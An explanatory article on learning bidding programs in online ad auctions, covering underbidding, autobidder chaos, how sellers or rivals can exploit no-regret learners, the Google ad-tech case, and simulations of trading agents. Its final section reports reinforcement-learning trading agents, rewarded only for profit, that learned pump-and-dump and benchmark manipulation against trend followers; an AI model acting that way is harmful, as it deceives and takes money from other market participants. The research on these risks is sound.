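Suppose two programs bid in a second-price auction for a slot worth $10 to one advertiser and $5 to the other. Both bid in whole dollars and never above the slot's value to their advertiser. A bid's weight again doubles for every $2 it would have earned. In the first round, the high-value program happens to bid $3. After that, it always bids $6 or more.

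| Low-value program's bid | Profit if placed in round 1 | Profit if placed in any later round | Final weight | Chance of placing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $1 or $2 | $0 | $0 | 1 each | 12% each |
| $3 (a tie in round 1) | $1 on average | $0 | 1.41 | 17% |
| $4 or $5 | $2 | $0 | 2 each | 24% each |

From the second round on, the low-value program earns nothing whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing and it keeps bidding about $3 on average. The high-value program wins every auction and pays that bid, so the seller gets about $3 instead of the $5 that truthful bidding would bring. The low-value program has almost no regret, since no fixed bid would have earned it more than $2 in total.

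The high-value program stays above $5 because bids from $6 to $10 all beat every bid the other program can make, and they all cost the same. Bids of $5 or less sometimes lose, so the program comes to give them less weight than the higher bids. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that programs using multiplicative weights generally behave this way. With values of 1 and 0.5, the winner's bids end up spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the loser's bids cover the whole range from 0 to 0.5, and the average price is below 0.5. An advertiser can therefore gain by telling its own program that a slot is worth more than it is.

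In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the high-value program lowers its bid towards its rival's. If it drops to $3, the low-value program's feedback shows that a bid of $4 would have won and earned $1, so that program raises its bids. The price settles close to $5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for mean-based learners, which rarely place a bid whose average past result is clearly worse than another's, provided that play converges. Convergence was very slow when the two values were equal.

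Low regret alone would not guarantee that price. In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, two programs that each value an item at 1 always tie, bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. The average price is only about 0.46, and each program earns about 0.271 per auction. A fixed bid just above 0.46 would win half the auctions and earn 0.54 in each, for an average of 0.27, and no other fixed bid does better. So neither program has any regret, even though the seller gets less than half of the competitive price.

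A stricter standard, low swap regret, rules this pattern out. Swap regret is how much more a bidder would have earned by replacing one bid with another every time it used that bid. A program in the example could replace each bid of 0 with 0.01 and win all of those auctions instead of half. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) proves that if all bidders have little swap regret, first-price revenue gets close to the second-highest value in a number of rounds that grows with k⁵/ε². Here k is the number of steps between the lowest and highest bid, and ε is how far revenue may fall short of that value, beyond any shortfall caused by the bid steps.

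This bound grows much more slowly than the earlier ones, but it is still large. With 20 steps and an ε of 0.1, k⁵/ε² is 320 million, before constants. The bidders in Ipsen and Skoulakis's simulations converged faster than the bound suggests.

### Which format should a seller choose?

The results for first-price auctions conflict less than they seem to, because Kolumbus and Nisan's programs learn what every bid would have earned. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs also bid competitively once they had that information.

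| Bidders | Competitive price | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, equal values, own results only | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Q-learning, equal values, lowest winning bid revealed | 0.95 | Close to 0.95 | – |
| Multiplicative weights, values of 1 and 0.5, results of all bids known | 0.50 | About 0.50 | Below 0.50 |

How far ahead a program looks also matters. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) studied learners that rarely take an action if another has almost always done better, including mean-based learners and those with vanishing swap regret. They prove that such learners end up at competitive prices in a standard pricing game with two sellers. This result need not hold for Q-learning programs that remember the last prices, because they may accept less profit now to avoid a price war later. The memoryless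 programs in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions could not plan ahead like this, so missing feedback better explains their behavior.

The problem in second-price auctions arises when the same bidder loses every time. When two programs have equal values, neither keeps losing for long. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that mean-based bidders learn to bid their true values in second-price auctions, with high probability, after enough initial exploration. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, Q-learning programs with values of 1 and 0.83 also bid around 0.83, perhaps because they started with high estimates for every bid and therefore tried them all.

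A seller who uses first-price rules therefore has good reason to reveal the lowest winning bid, at least if the bidders' programs have no memory. Second-price rules are riskier for the seller when two advertisers compete for the same slot all day and one of them always values it more. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller to lose less on real platforms, where many advertisers with varying values take part, but they do not assume that the loss is small.

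In a second-price auction, an advertiser who bids by hand still does best by bidding truthfully, whatever the programs do. If this advertiser has the highest value, they pay less for the slot when rival programs mistakenly bid too low. If not, their truthful bid sets a minimum for the price that the winning program pays.

### Adding a little randomness

The seller can also give the losing program something to learn from. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) first shows that the problem affects truthful auctions in general if the outcome never depends on chance. In a second-price auction, a losing program that learns strictly faster than the winner can learn to bid its true value while the winner's bids are still low enough to beat. If it learns no faster, it keeps underbidding however long the auctions continue. Reserve prices do not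 fully make up for the lost revenue.

Their remedy is to mix in an auction in which bidding one's true value earns strictly more than any other bid, whatever the rival does. In the example with values of $10 and $5, suppose the seller sets aside one auction in 50 for each advertiser. The seller draws a price at random from $0.50, $1.50 and so on up to $9.50, and the advertiser buys at that price if its bid is higher. For the low-value program, a bid of $5 earns $0.50 more than a bid of $4 when the price is $4.50. This happens in one of 500 auctions, so the average advantage is a tenth of a cent per auction.

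An advantage of a tenth of a cent per auction adds up to $100 after 100,000 auctions, enough to double the weight of the $5 bid 50 times relative to the $4 bid. The low-value program then bids $5 almost always. The seller earns $5 in the 96% of auctions that follow the ordinary rules and less in the others, for an average of about $4.93 instead of $3.

More randomness in the auction speeds up learning but means selling more slots at poor prices. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, with one fixed set of rules, the seller's total shortfall over T auctions must grow about as fast as T^(3/4). A seller can reduce this to about √T by running a randomised auction first and then switching to an ordinary second-price auction. For a million auctions, that is about 1,000 instead of 31,600, ignoring constants. The time of the switch must be fixed in advance, because if it depended on the bids, bidders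 would have a reason to manipulate it.

The proofs assume that values stay constant and that programs learn what every bid would have earned. A person who bids their true value is safe in these auctions even without those assumptions, though they might occasionally lose a slot to someone who values it less.

### Programs in search auctions

Programs also bid low in the multi-slot auctions that search engines run. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) simulated GSP and VCG auctions with up to five bidders who valued clicks differently. Some used Q-learning and others a neural network. The programs could take past auctions into account.

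In one example of the benchmark for generalized second-price (GSP) auctions, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots receive 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. In the standard competitive equilibrium, the advertisers below the top slot bid about 3.15, 2.3, 1.6 and 1. The simulated programs mostly bid less than such benchmarks, and under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rules they bid less than their true values. VCG revenue was close to GSP revenue or below it. The two formats ranked the same way in laboratory experiments with people, but people paid the seller at least as much as theory predicts. Replacing people with programs could therefore lower a search engine's revenue even if the auction rules stay the same.

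In Decarolis and colleagues' study, better information reduced the seller's revenue, raised advertisers' profits and sent more slots to the advertisers who valued them most. Differences in the programs and the information they received may explain why this looks like the reverse of Banchio and Skrzypacz's result. Telling a memoryless program what it should have bid makes it compete, but Decarolis and colleagues' programs had memory and started with a better understanding of the auction, which may have made it easier to keep bids down. A search engine might therefore prefer to reveal less. A bidder also earned more when it had better information than the others, so people bidding by hand have reason to worry about the information available to rivals' software.

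Revenue fell further when advertisers bid through the same agency, as they often do. Suppose an agency's two clients would bid $10 and $8 for a slot in a second-price auction, and an outsider bids $5. If both clients bid, the winner pays $8. If the agency enters only the higher bid, the winner pays $5. The outsider loses the slot either way, but the winning client's autobidder can spend the $3 it saves on outbidding the outsider elsewhere. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* that a group of autobidders coordinating this way gets more total value and meets its return targets more reliably than if they bid independently.

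### Autobidders that buy value at a loss

Autobidders often scale all their bids by a single number, the bid multiplier m. The program estimates what each slot is worth, divides by the advertiser's target return, and multiplies the result by m. The shoe shop's starting bid of $0.10 uses an m of 1, and raising m to 1.1 raises all its bids by 10%.

In a second-price auction, a program like this can have a good reason to pay more for a slot than the slot is worth. Suppose two slots are each worth $10 after dividing by the target return. The highest rival bid is $6 for the first slot and $11 for the second, where the rival is a person who bids their true value. At an m of 1, the autobidder bids $10 for each slot and wins only the first, with $4 to spare. At an m of 1.2, it bids $12 for each, wins both, and pays $17 for $20 of value, so it still meets its target. The person values the second slot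 at $11 but loses it to an advertiser for whom it is worth $10. A profit-maximising bidder would have bid no more than $10 for that slot.

Theorists measure how much value an auction loses by comparing the best possible total value with the total in the worst equilibrium. They cap each advertiser's value at what its budget allows. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues calculated these ratios for first-price auctions, including those with no-regret learners. The table converts the ratios into the share of the best possible value that the auction guarantees. The last column assumes that the seller can predict values well enough to set every reserve price to at least half of the most it could extract.

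| Bidders | Worst-case ratio | Guaranteed share | Guaranteed share with good reserve prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only profit maximisers | 1.58 | 63% | 82% |
| Only value maximisers | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| A mixture | 2.18 | 46% | 61% |

The mixture most closely matches a market where some people still bid by hand for profit. Its guarantee is the weakest of the three, but only slightly weaker than the one for value maximisers alone. All three guarantees are worst-case bounds on the total, so they don't predict the actual loss or show how much of it falls on the people.

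A two-slot example shows how second-price rules can produce an outcome near the 50% limit. Slot 1 is worth $10 to advertiser A and $1 to advertiser B, and slot 2 is worth $1 to A and $10 to B. The best assignment has a total value of $20. Suppose A's multiplier is 20 and B's is 1. A wins slot 1 at a price of $1 and, by bidding $20, wins slot 2 at a price of $10. A pays $11 for $11 of value, which just meets its target. B would have to pay $20 for a slot worth $10 to it, so it doesn't outbid A. The total value is $11, or 55% of the best possible.

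### Bids that never settle

Each autobidder adjusts its multiplier while its rivals adjust theirs, so the bids might never reach an equilibrium. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that even two autobidders bidding for two slots can behave chaotically, meaning that their bids follow a fixed rule with no randomness, but tiny differences at the start grow until prediction is impossible.

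In their example, each advertiser has a favourite slot worth $2 and values the other slot at $1. If both use the same multiplier m, each wins its favourite and pays the rival's bid for it, which is m dollars. Each therefore has 2 − m dollars to spare. A common adjustment rule then sets

new m = m × e^(η × (2 − m))

where η is the learning rate. If m is below 2, it rises, and if m is above 2, it falls. The table follows the rule for eight steps.

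| Step | η = 0.9, starting at 1.00 | η = 1.5, starting at 1.00 | η = 1.5, starting at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | 4.48 | 4.46 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 1.86 | 3.34 | 2.92 |
| 7 | 2.11 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 4.60 | 4.90 |

The multiplier approaches 2 at the lower learning rate but overshoots it each time at the higher rate, where two starting points only 0.01 apart soon lead to quite different bids. The proof of chaos for this example applies to learning rates above about 1.61, though simulations already look irregular at 1.5.

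A smaller learning rate can avoid this. In this example, so can keeping the multiplier from falling below 1, which is sensible anyway because lower bids never help a value maximiser in a second-price auction. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore put more weight on a second result, in which the multipliers change continuously and never fall below 1. They prove that autobidders can imitate, to any desired accuracy, a broad class of systems that includes Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. The imitation was also chaotic in numerical tests. This chaos does not depend on large adjustments, but it does need a carefully designed set of slots, reserve prices and helper bidders, so it is hard to judge how often something similar would occur on a real platform.

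Chaotic bids do not always hurt the seller or the advertisers as a group. In simulations of the two-slot example, the average price still approached $2, the same as when bids settle down. But in another example, with a single autobidder and many reserve prices, chaos left both average revenue and total value far below their equilibrium levels. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work by Gaitonde and colleagues and by Lucier and colleagues that guarantees half of the best possible value, at least for some adjustment rules, even if the bids never converge.

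An advertiser who bids by hand against such programs could see the winning price change fortyfold between one adjustment and the next, as it does in the first two steps at η = 1.5, even though nobody's budget, target or valuation has changed. If they raised their bid after every loss and lowered it after every win, they would be reacting to noise. In a second-price auction, they can ignore the swings and bid what the slot is worth to them. In a first-price auction, they have to estimate the winning price, and the last few results may not predict the next one well.

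## Who can exploit a learning bidder?

A seller who knows how a bidding program learns can make it overpay, and a rival bidder can sometimes profit from the same knowledge. Users can also gain by lying to their own programs. Theorists have proved all this for common no-regret learners and have designed programs that resist such exploitation. There is much less evidence that anyone does it in real auctions. A platform that both runs the auction and supplies the bidding program is best placed to exploit it, because the platform already knows how the program works.

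### How a seller can bait a learner

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The buyer's value for the item changes at random each round, much as the value of an ad slot depends on who is visiting the page. The buyer uses a mean-based learner, which rarely places a bid whose past results are clearly worse than another's.

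The precise definition uses the total that each bid would have earned so far. A learner is mean-based over T rounds if, for some γ that shrinks towards zero as T grows, it places a bid with probability at most γ whenever that bid's total is more than γT below another's. If values vary, the learner keeps separate totals for each value. Multiplicative weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based.

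This example scales up one of theirs. An advertiser faces 600 auctions with no rival bidders. The slot is worth $2.50 in half of them, $5 in a quarter and $10 in a quarter. A seller can earn at most $2.50 per auction with a fixed price, or $1,500 in total. Suppose the seller instead accepts only bids of $10, charging nothing in the first 300 auctions and the full $10 after that.

| Value of the slot | Profit from bidding $10, auctions 1–300 | Profit from bidding $10, auctions 301–600 | Program stops bidding $10 |
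|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $2.50 | −$7.50 | After auction 400 |
| $5 | $5 | −$5 | Never |
| $10 | $10 | $0 | Never |

On $5 slots, the program's losses use up its early gains only at the final auction, so it keeps paying twice what each slot is worth. The seller earns $1,000 between auctions 301 and 400, when the program buys every slot, and another $1,000 after that, when it buys half of them. This total is a third more than the best fixed price would bring. The advertiser's profit is $750, compared with $1,500 at a fixed price of $2.50. The program still has no regret, because always bidding $0 or always bidding $10, the only two possible bids, would not have earned more at any of the three values.

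If the seller offers more bids to choose from and times price rises carefully, it can take almost all of the $3,000 that the slots are worth. Braverman and colleagues prove that one set of rules achieves this against any mean-based learner, whatever the distribution of values. *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the approach to values that follow no fixed distribution. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) points out that a seller can take no more than the full value from any no-regret learner, since a buyer can always bid zero and lose nothing.

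These rules are unusual because they reward the program for bidding far more than a slot is worth. An advertiser could help protect itself by forbidding such bids, but the seller could still profit by lowering a reserve price over time.

Suppose the same advertiser faces first-price auctions with a reserve of $5 for the first 200 rounds and $2.50 for the next 400. For a $10 slot, a bid of $5 earns the advertiser $5 from the start, while a bid of $2.50 earns nothing until round 201 and $7.50 after that. The lower bid's total does not match the higher bid's until round 600. The program therefore keeps paying $5 for slots it could have bought for $2.50, and the seller earns $1,750 in total.

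Braverman and colleagues point out that the learner in these examples cannot know whether a price change is permanent, so it is less foolish than it may look. They also cite work by Nekipelov and colleagues showing that bidding on Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning. That makes the threat more plausible, but many no-regret learners are not mean-based.

### Learners that resist the seller

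In the two-phase example, the program stops paying $10 for the cheapest slots after auction 400. If it had bid on $5 slots the way it bid on the cheapest ones, it would have made $250 on them instead of nothing. Braverman and colleagues designed a learner that makes this comparison. It has low regret relative to every fixed bid and also relative to bidding as it would have if the slot had been worth less.

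A seller can earn only negligibly more from this learner than by charging the best fixed price. The proof treats the learner like a bidder in a truthful auction, who cannot gain by pretending to have a different value. With one buyer, no truthful auction earns more than the best fixed price.

This protection increases the learner's regret. In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) calculate that when values vary continuously, regret over T auctions grows like T^(7/8), compared with √T for ordinary algorithms. For a million auctions, that is about 178,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

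Kumar and colleagues found a defence for first-price auctions, online gradient ascent, that needs less computation. Their program tracks how often it places each bid and reserves higher bids for more valuable slots. After each auction, it calculates how its expected profit would have changed if it had placed each bid slightly more often, and adjusts those frequencies accordingly.

An example shows why this limits the seller. Suppose slot values are spread evenly between $0 and $10. The best fixed price is $5, which sells half the slots and earns an average of $2.50 per auction. Now suppose the reserve is $5 and the program bids $5 for every slot worth at least $3. It wins 70% of the auctions and pays an average of $3.50 per auction. The least valuable slot it wins is worth $3, so bidding $5 for slots worth slightly less would lose about $2 on each.

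More generally, let q be the share of auctions the program wins and w the value of the least valuable slot it wins. Then

Seller's revenue per auction = q × w − sum over winning bids of [how often the program places the bid × (w − bid)]

In the example, this is 0.7 × 3 − 0.7 × (3 − 5) = 2.10 + 1.40 = $3.50. The first part, q × w, is what a fixed price of w would earn, so it cannot exceed $2.50. The second part is the program's average loss, so the seller can beat the best fixed price only while the program places money-losing bids more often than it should. Always bidding zero would avoid those losses, so a program with low regret on this measure cannot keep losing money this way for long.

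Other algorithms also protect the bidder if they learn from these marginal effects instead of from the profit each bid would have earned. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a single bidder, even one who must estimate the distribution of values while bidding. It also shows that low regret in actual profit is not enough protection. In one example, a bidder does better than every fixed strategy, yet the seller still earns substantially more than the best fixed price would bring.

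In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, Zhao (2026) independently proved a similar result for several bidders who all use such programs. Even multiplicative weights becomes robust this way. The result still holds if the seller changes the auction format every round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bidder who bids zero never pays.

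The protection only stops the seller from earning more than the best truthful auction would, and that auction may already have a high reserve price. The proofs also assume that values come from a stable distribution and that bidders receive detailed feedback after each auction, which real platforms may not provide.

### What a rival can gain

A rival bidder cannot change the auction's rules but can influence what a learner experiences. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, the rival can earn close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is the most the rival could earn by announcing a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner choose its best response.

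The rival can sometimes earn more against a mean-based learner. The table adapts one of their games, with the rival's payoff first in each cell and the learner's second.

| Rival's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The rival would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner does best with Middle.

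Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the rival plays Top for the first 500. By then, Left would have earned the learner 50 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500. The rival then switches to Bottom. After about 50 more rounds, Left's total falls below zero and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn it 1 per round, but Middle's total does not get back to zero until the game ends. The rival earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

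The learner would have earned 450 more by playing Middle every time it played Right, so its swap regret is high. Deng and colleagues prove that a rival cannot do significantly better than the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. Ipsen and Skoulakis show that when such learners bid in a first-price auction, revenue comes close to the second-highest value, so low swap regret can protect both the bidder and the seller.

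Whether a rival can exploit a learning bidder in a first-price auction depends on what the rival knows. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) proves that a rival cannot significantly beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner whose value is fixed and public, but may earn many times that amount if the learner's value is private and varies.

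In their example, the item is worth 1 to the rival and 2, 4, 8 or more to the learner. The rival wants the learner to bid low so that the rival can win at a low price. A learner that values the item highly will bid low only if low bids nearly always win, so the rival starts by mostly bidding low. It then bids more aggressively in stages. Because low bids earned the learner so much in the early rounds, the learner keeps placing them and begins to lose. No single strategy announced in advance could work this well against every value the learner might have.

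A person would find it hard to exploit a learner without knowing its algorithm. In a game from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds needed to discover the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but much more slowly against one with low swap regret. Some exploitable learners may therefore be harder for a newcomer to figure out. Facing several learners also weakens the rival's position. In an example from *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), a player facing two no-regret learners earns less than the Stackelberg value.

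People can exploit a simple program that they understand. In the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, many participants repeatedly undercut a program after learning its strategy. But that program had stopped learning, so the experiment didn't test whether people can manipulate a learner's memory over thousands of auctions.

### Lying to one's own agent

An advertiser normally tells a bidding program what a slot is worth, and the program chooses the bids. In a second-price auction, the advertiser may do better by exaggerating that value. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two advertisers whose programs both used multiplicative weights. Suppose the slot is worth $4 to one advertiser and $5 to the other. If both report truthfully, the $4 advertiser's program almost always loses. If that advertiser claims a value of $10 instead, their program soon wins every auction and pays less than $4 on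 average, so the advertiser makes a profit.

Exaggerating works because a program that keeps losing second-price auctions has nothing to learn from, so it continues to underbid. The larger the exaggeration, the less the rival program learns before it starts losing every time, and the lower the average price. With an extreme exaggeration, the winner pays about half of what the other user reported.

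If both users can choose what value to report, the one who reports more has reason to report as high a value as possible. The other loses with any lower report, so they have no particular reason to be truthful either. Kolumbus and Nisan find many possible equilibria and cannot predict the seller's revenue. The user who values the slot less may win it.

In these first-price auctions, the price settles close to the lower of the two reported values. For the users, this is like an ordinary second-price auction with truthful bids, so neither can gain more than a negligible amount by misreporting their value.

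This result does not cover every first-price auction, because Kolumbus and Nisan assume that each user's value stays fixed and that the programs' play converges. Kumar and colleagues, citing Braverman's group, note that when values vary, users can gain by misreporting them to mean-based programs. With the version of gradient ascent that does not need the distribution of values, the total gain from lying over T auctions is at most proportional to √T, so the gain per auction shrinks towards zero.

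Users can also gain by misreporting their values when a first-price auction sells several slots. Kolumbus and Nisan considered two users who value a click equally and compete for two slots, one of which gets twice as many clicks as the other. With truthful reports, the seller received 46% of the total value. When both users chose their reports strategically, one exaggerated their value as much as possible, the other understated theirs somewhat, and the seller received only 11%. These figures come from formulas that closely match the simulations but that Kolumbus and Nisan have not fully proved.

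### Choosing a budget or a target

*No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that an overwhelming majority of advertisers use autobidders that maximise value subject to a target return. In first-price auctions too, these programs may spend the savings from cheap slots on expensive ones. Suppose a slot is worth $5 and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be $0 or $10. If ties go to the program, a bid of $0 wins half the auctions for free. If the program instead bids $10 a third of the time and $0 otherwise, it wins two thirds of the auctions. Averaged over all auctions, it receives $3.33 of value and pays $3.33. This meets a target of $1 of value per dollar spent, but the advertiser makes no profit.

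An advertiser who wants profit may therefore set a stricter target than they need. In the earlier example, two slots are worth $10 each, and the rival bids in a second-price auction are $6 and $11. With a target of $1 of value per dollar spent, the autobidder buys both slots and makes a profit of $3. With a target of $1.50, it buys only the first and makes $4.

An advertiser can also save money by understating their budget. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) gives an example in which a platform sells page views to two advertisers. The first values the views at $10 in total and has a budget of $6, while the second values them at $4 and has a budget of $4. The platform scales down each advertiser's bids to fit their budget and charges everyone the same price per view. The first advertiser buys everything for $6. If they had declared a budget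 of $4, they would have bought everything for $4 under the same rules.

The incentive to lie is probably much smaller in a large market, where one advertiser has little effect on prices. Caragiannis and colleagues cite tests by Conitzer's group on real advertising data, in which advertisers had very little to gain by misreporting values or budgets under these rules. They also cite a proof by Alimohammadi and colleagues that neither first-price nor second-price auctions always reward honest reports to autobidders.

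Caragiannis and colleagues prove that this system earns the platform at least half of the maximum it could earn by charging each advertiser a different price. When campaigns start and end on different days and the platform cannot predict new ones, the guarantee falls to a quarter. Both results assume advertisers do not act strategically. If they understate their budgets, the platform is guaranteed a share of a smaller maximum.

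### When the platform supplies the bidder

An advertising platform often supplies the program that bids in its own auctions. The program is supposed to help advertisers pay less, which would reduce the platform's revenue. Kumar and colleagues note that platforms often know advertisers' bidding algorithms in detail and may even design them. A platform with that knowledge has the information the seller in Braverman's model needs.

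The platform may not need to bait the program if the advertiser has told it what a click is worth, because it could set a reserve price just below that amount. If the advertiser has set a target return instead, the platform could raise prices until the campaign barely meets the target. The advertiser would see a successful campaign and might never learn that the same clicks could have cost less.

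Competition might limit this. Kolumbus and Nisan expect that if a platform's program served the auctioneer too well, another company would offer advertisers a better one. But advertisers would have to notice the problem first, and search engines rarely publish how they set reserve prices. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a start-up that is the only bidder for its own name but may still face a reserve that depends on its past bids. They mention anecdotal evidence that reserves in such auctions change over time, though this is far from proof that a platform is exploiting a learner.

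Researchers at platforms have studied how to respond to learning algorithms. *Pricing a Low-regret Seller* (Heidari, Mahdian and colleagues, 2016) considers an exchange that buys ad space from a website. Three of the researchers had Google email addresses. The website uses a no-regret algorithm to choose among exchanges, and the exchange cannot see what its competitors pay. It offers one price for a long series of page views, then lowers the price if it received most of them and raises it if it did not. After repeating this, it pays just above its competitors' average. The paper proves that the method works but does not report that any exchange used it. Two of the three researchers who proposed gradient ascent as a defence also worked at Google.

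The US government's antitrust case over Google's advertising technology offers better evidence of what a platform has done. Google ran the software that websites use to sell ad space, the exchange that held the auctions, and tools that bid on behalf of advertisers. One of the practices the government challenged was dynamic revenue share, which automatically changed the exchange's fee from one auction to the next.

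Suppose an advertiser bids $1.00 and the website will accept no less than $0.85. If the exchange took its usual 20% fee, the website would receive $0.80 and refuse the sale. The exchange could win the slot by cutting its fee to 15%, then make up the difference with a higher fee in another auction. This shows that a platform can adjust the terms of individual auctions automatically and in its own interest, but not that Google trained advertisers' programs to overpay.

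In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software that websites use to sell ad space, and had unlawfully tied the two products together. She rejected the government's claim that Google also monopolised the networks advertisers use to buy space. The ruling concerned the exclusion of competitors, not the exploitation of learning algorithms.

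The court held a hearing on remedies in September 2025 and heard closing arguments that November, but had not yet ruled at that point. The government wanted Google to sell its exchange, while Google proposed making its products work better with competitors' products. A sale would separate the exchange from Google's bidding tools, but any new owner that offered its own bidding program would face the same conflict of interest.

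## Can trading agents learn to manipulate prices?

A trader can mislead anyone who learns from market prices, much as a seller can bait a learning bidder by controlling what it experiences. In simulations, trading agents rewarded only for profit have learned to do this without being told to. Some pushed a price up and sold to the traders who followed it. Others placed orders that misled traders about supply or demand. Experiments with people have so far used a much simpler program with a fixed strategy. It distorted prices in some markets and often lost money.

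### Misleading with trades and with orders

Manipulation by trades means buying or selling to move the price, then profiting from how others react. In a pump-and-dump scheme, a trader drives a price up and sells to the people who join in. Manipulation by orders works through the order book instead. A spoofer, for example, typically places a large order, cancels it soon afterwards and trades in the opposite direction.

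Manipulation through trades and manipulation through spoof orders both depend on someone drawing inferences from the market. Suppose that a share costs $100, that each share bought raises the price by $1, and that each share sold lowers it by $1. A manipulator who buys three shares at $101, $102 and $103, then sells them at $102, $101 and $100, loses $3. But if other people take the rise as a sign of good news and push the price up to $106, the manipulator can sell at $105, $104 and $103 and make $6. Similarly, a spoof order that never trades has no effect unless someone sees it in the order book and responds to it.

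Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published reference price that may be calculated from recent trades. A trader who holds such contracts can profit overall by trading at unfavourable prices if this moves the benchmark enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a study by Shearer and colleagues in which a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a benchmark in this way.

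The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing, a form of manipulation, a crime in US commodities and futures markets. Definitions of manipulation usually refer to intent. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (2024) quotes Pirrong's, which covers only intentional conduct. It is hard to attribute intent to a Q-table, so researchers who simulate learning agents classify the agents' behaviour by its effect on other traders.

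### Agents that plan ahead

After their study of collusion, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied manipulation using more capable programs. Goldstein calls the earlier programs reactive because they only adjusted to past outcomes. The new ones had a planning module that helped them anticipate how the market would develop. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes planning as working out how present actions will affect the future conditions that profits depend on.

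An invented scheme shows why planning makes a difference. An agent buys at a loss of 5, waits one period, then sells for a gain of 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the scheme is worth −5 + 0.9² × 20 = 11.2. An agent that can predict how the price will respond can calculate this value before trying the scheme. A reactive Q-learning program has to learn from repeated attempts. If its learning rate is 0.1 and its estimates all start at zero, its estimate for buying falls to −0.5 after the first attempt, because it has recorded the loss but not yet connected it to the gain. Each attempt carries information about the gain back by only one step, and the program has to complete the scheme 18 times before its estimate for buying rises above zero. Until then, it buys only when it happens to explore.

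In the simulated market, the learning programs play a few informed speculators who know about changes in the asset's fundamental value. They trade with trend followers and with arbitrageurs, who trade against prices that look wrong but cannot keep the price at fundamental value on their own.

When good news arrives, the programs all buy heavily at once and push the price above its new fundamental value. The rise attracts trend followers. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back to fundamental value. In his slides, Goldstein (2026) calls this last step a "crash-like reversal". After bad news, the programs can do the reverse, driving the price below fundamental value and then buying back from trend followers who are selling.

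In this invented example, good news raises a share's fundamental value from $100 to $104. Two agents trade as a pair, and each day's trades all take place at one price.

| Day | Fundamental value | Price | What the two agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $104 | $103 | Buy 100 shares from other traders |
| 2 | $104 | $107 | Buy another 100 shares from other traders |
| 3 | $104 | $110 | Sell all 200 shares to trend followers |
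| 4 | $104 | $104 | Nothing |

The trend followers pay $22,000 for shares worth $20,800 and lose $1,200. The agents paid $21,000 for those shares, so they make $1,000. The other traders gain the remaining $200, because they sold too cheaply on the first day but at a good price on the second.

Buying on day 1 is ordinary informed trading. If the agents had stopped there and kept their 100 shares, they would have made $100 and moved the price closer to fundamental value. Buying on day 2 makes sense only as part of the manipulation, since the agents pay $107 for something they know is worth $104.

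The price in this example rises by $10 and then falls by $6, although fundamental value changed by only $4. Goldstein reports that prices in the simulations were more volatile and the market more fragile, but he gives no figure for either, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The effect may be small when few traders follow trends and large when most do.

### What holds the scheme together

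According to Dou, the programs converge on these strategies when feedback trading is strong, meaning that trend followers respond heavily to price changes. In the example, if trend followers responded weakly and bought only 50 shares at $110, and the agents had to sell the other 150 at $104, the agents would receive $21,100 and make $100. They could have earned the same $100 without any of the risk by buying 100 shares on day 1 and holding them.

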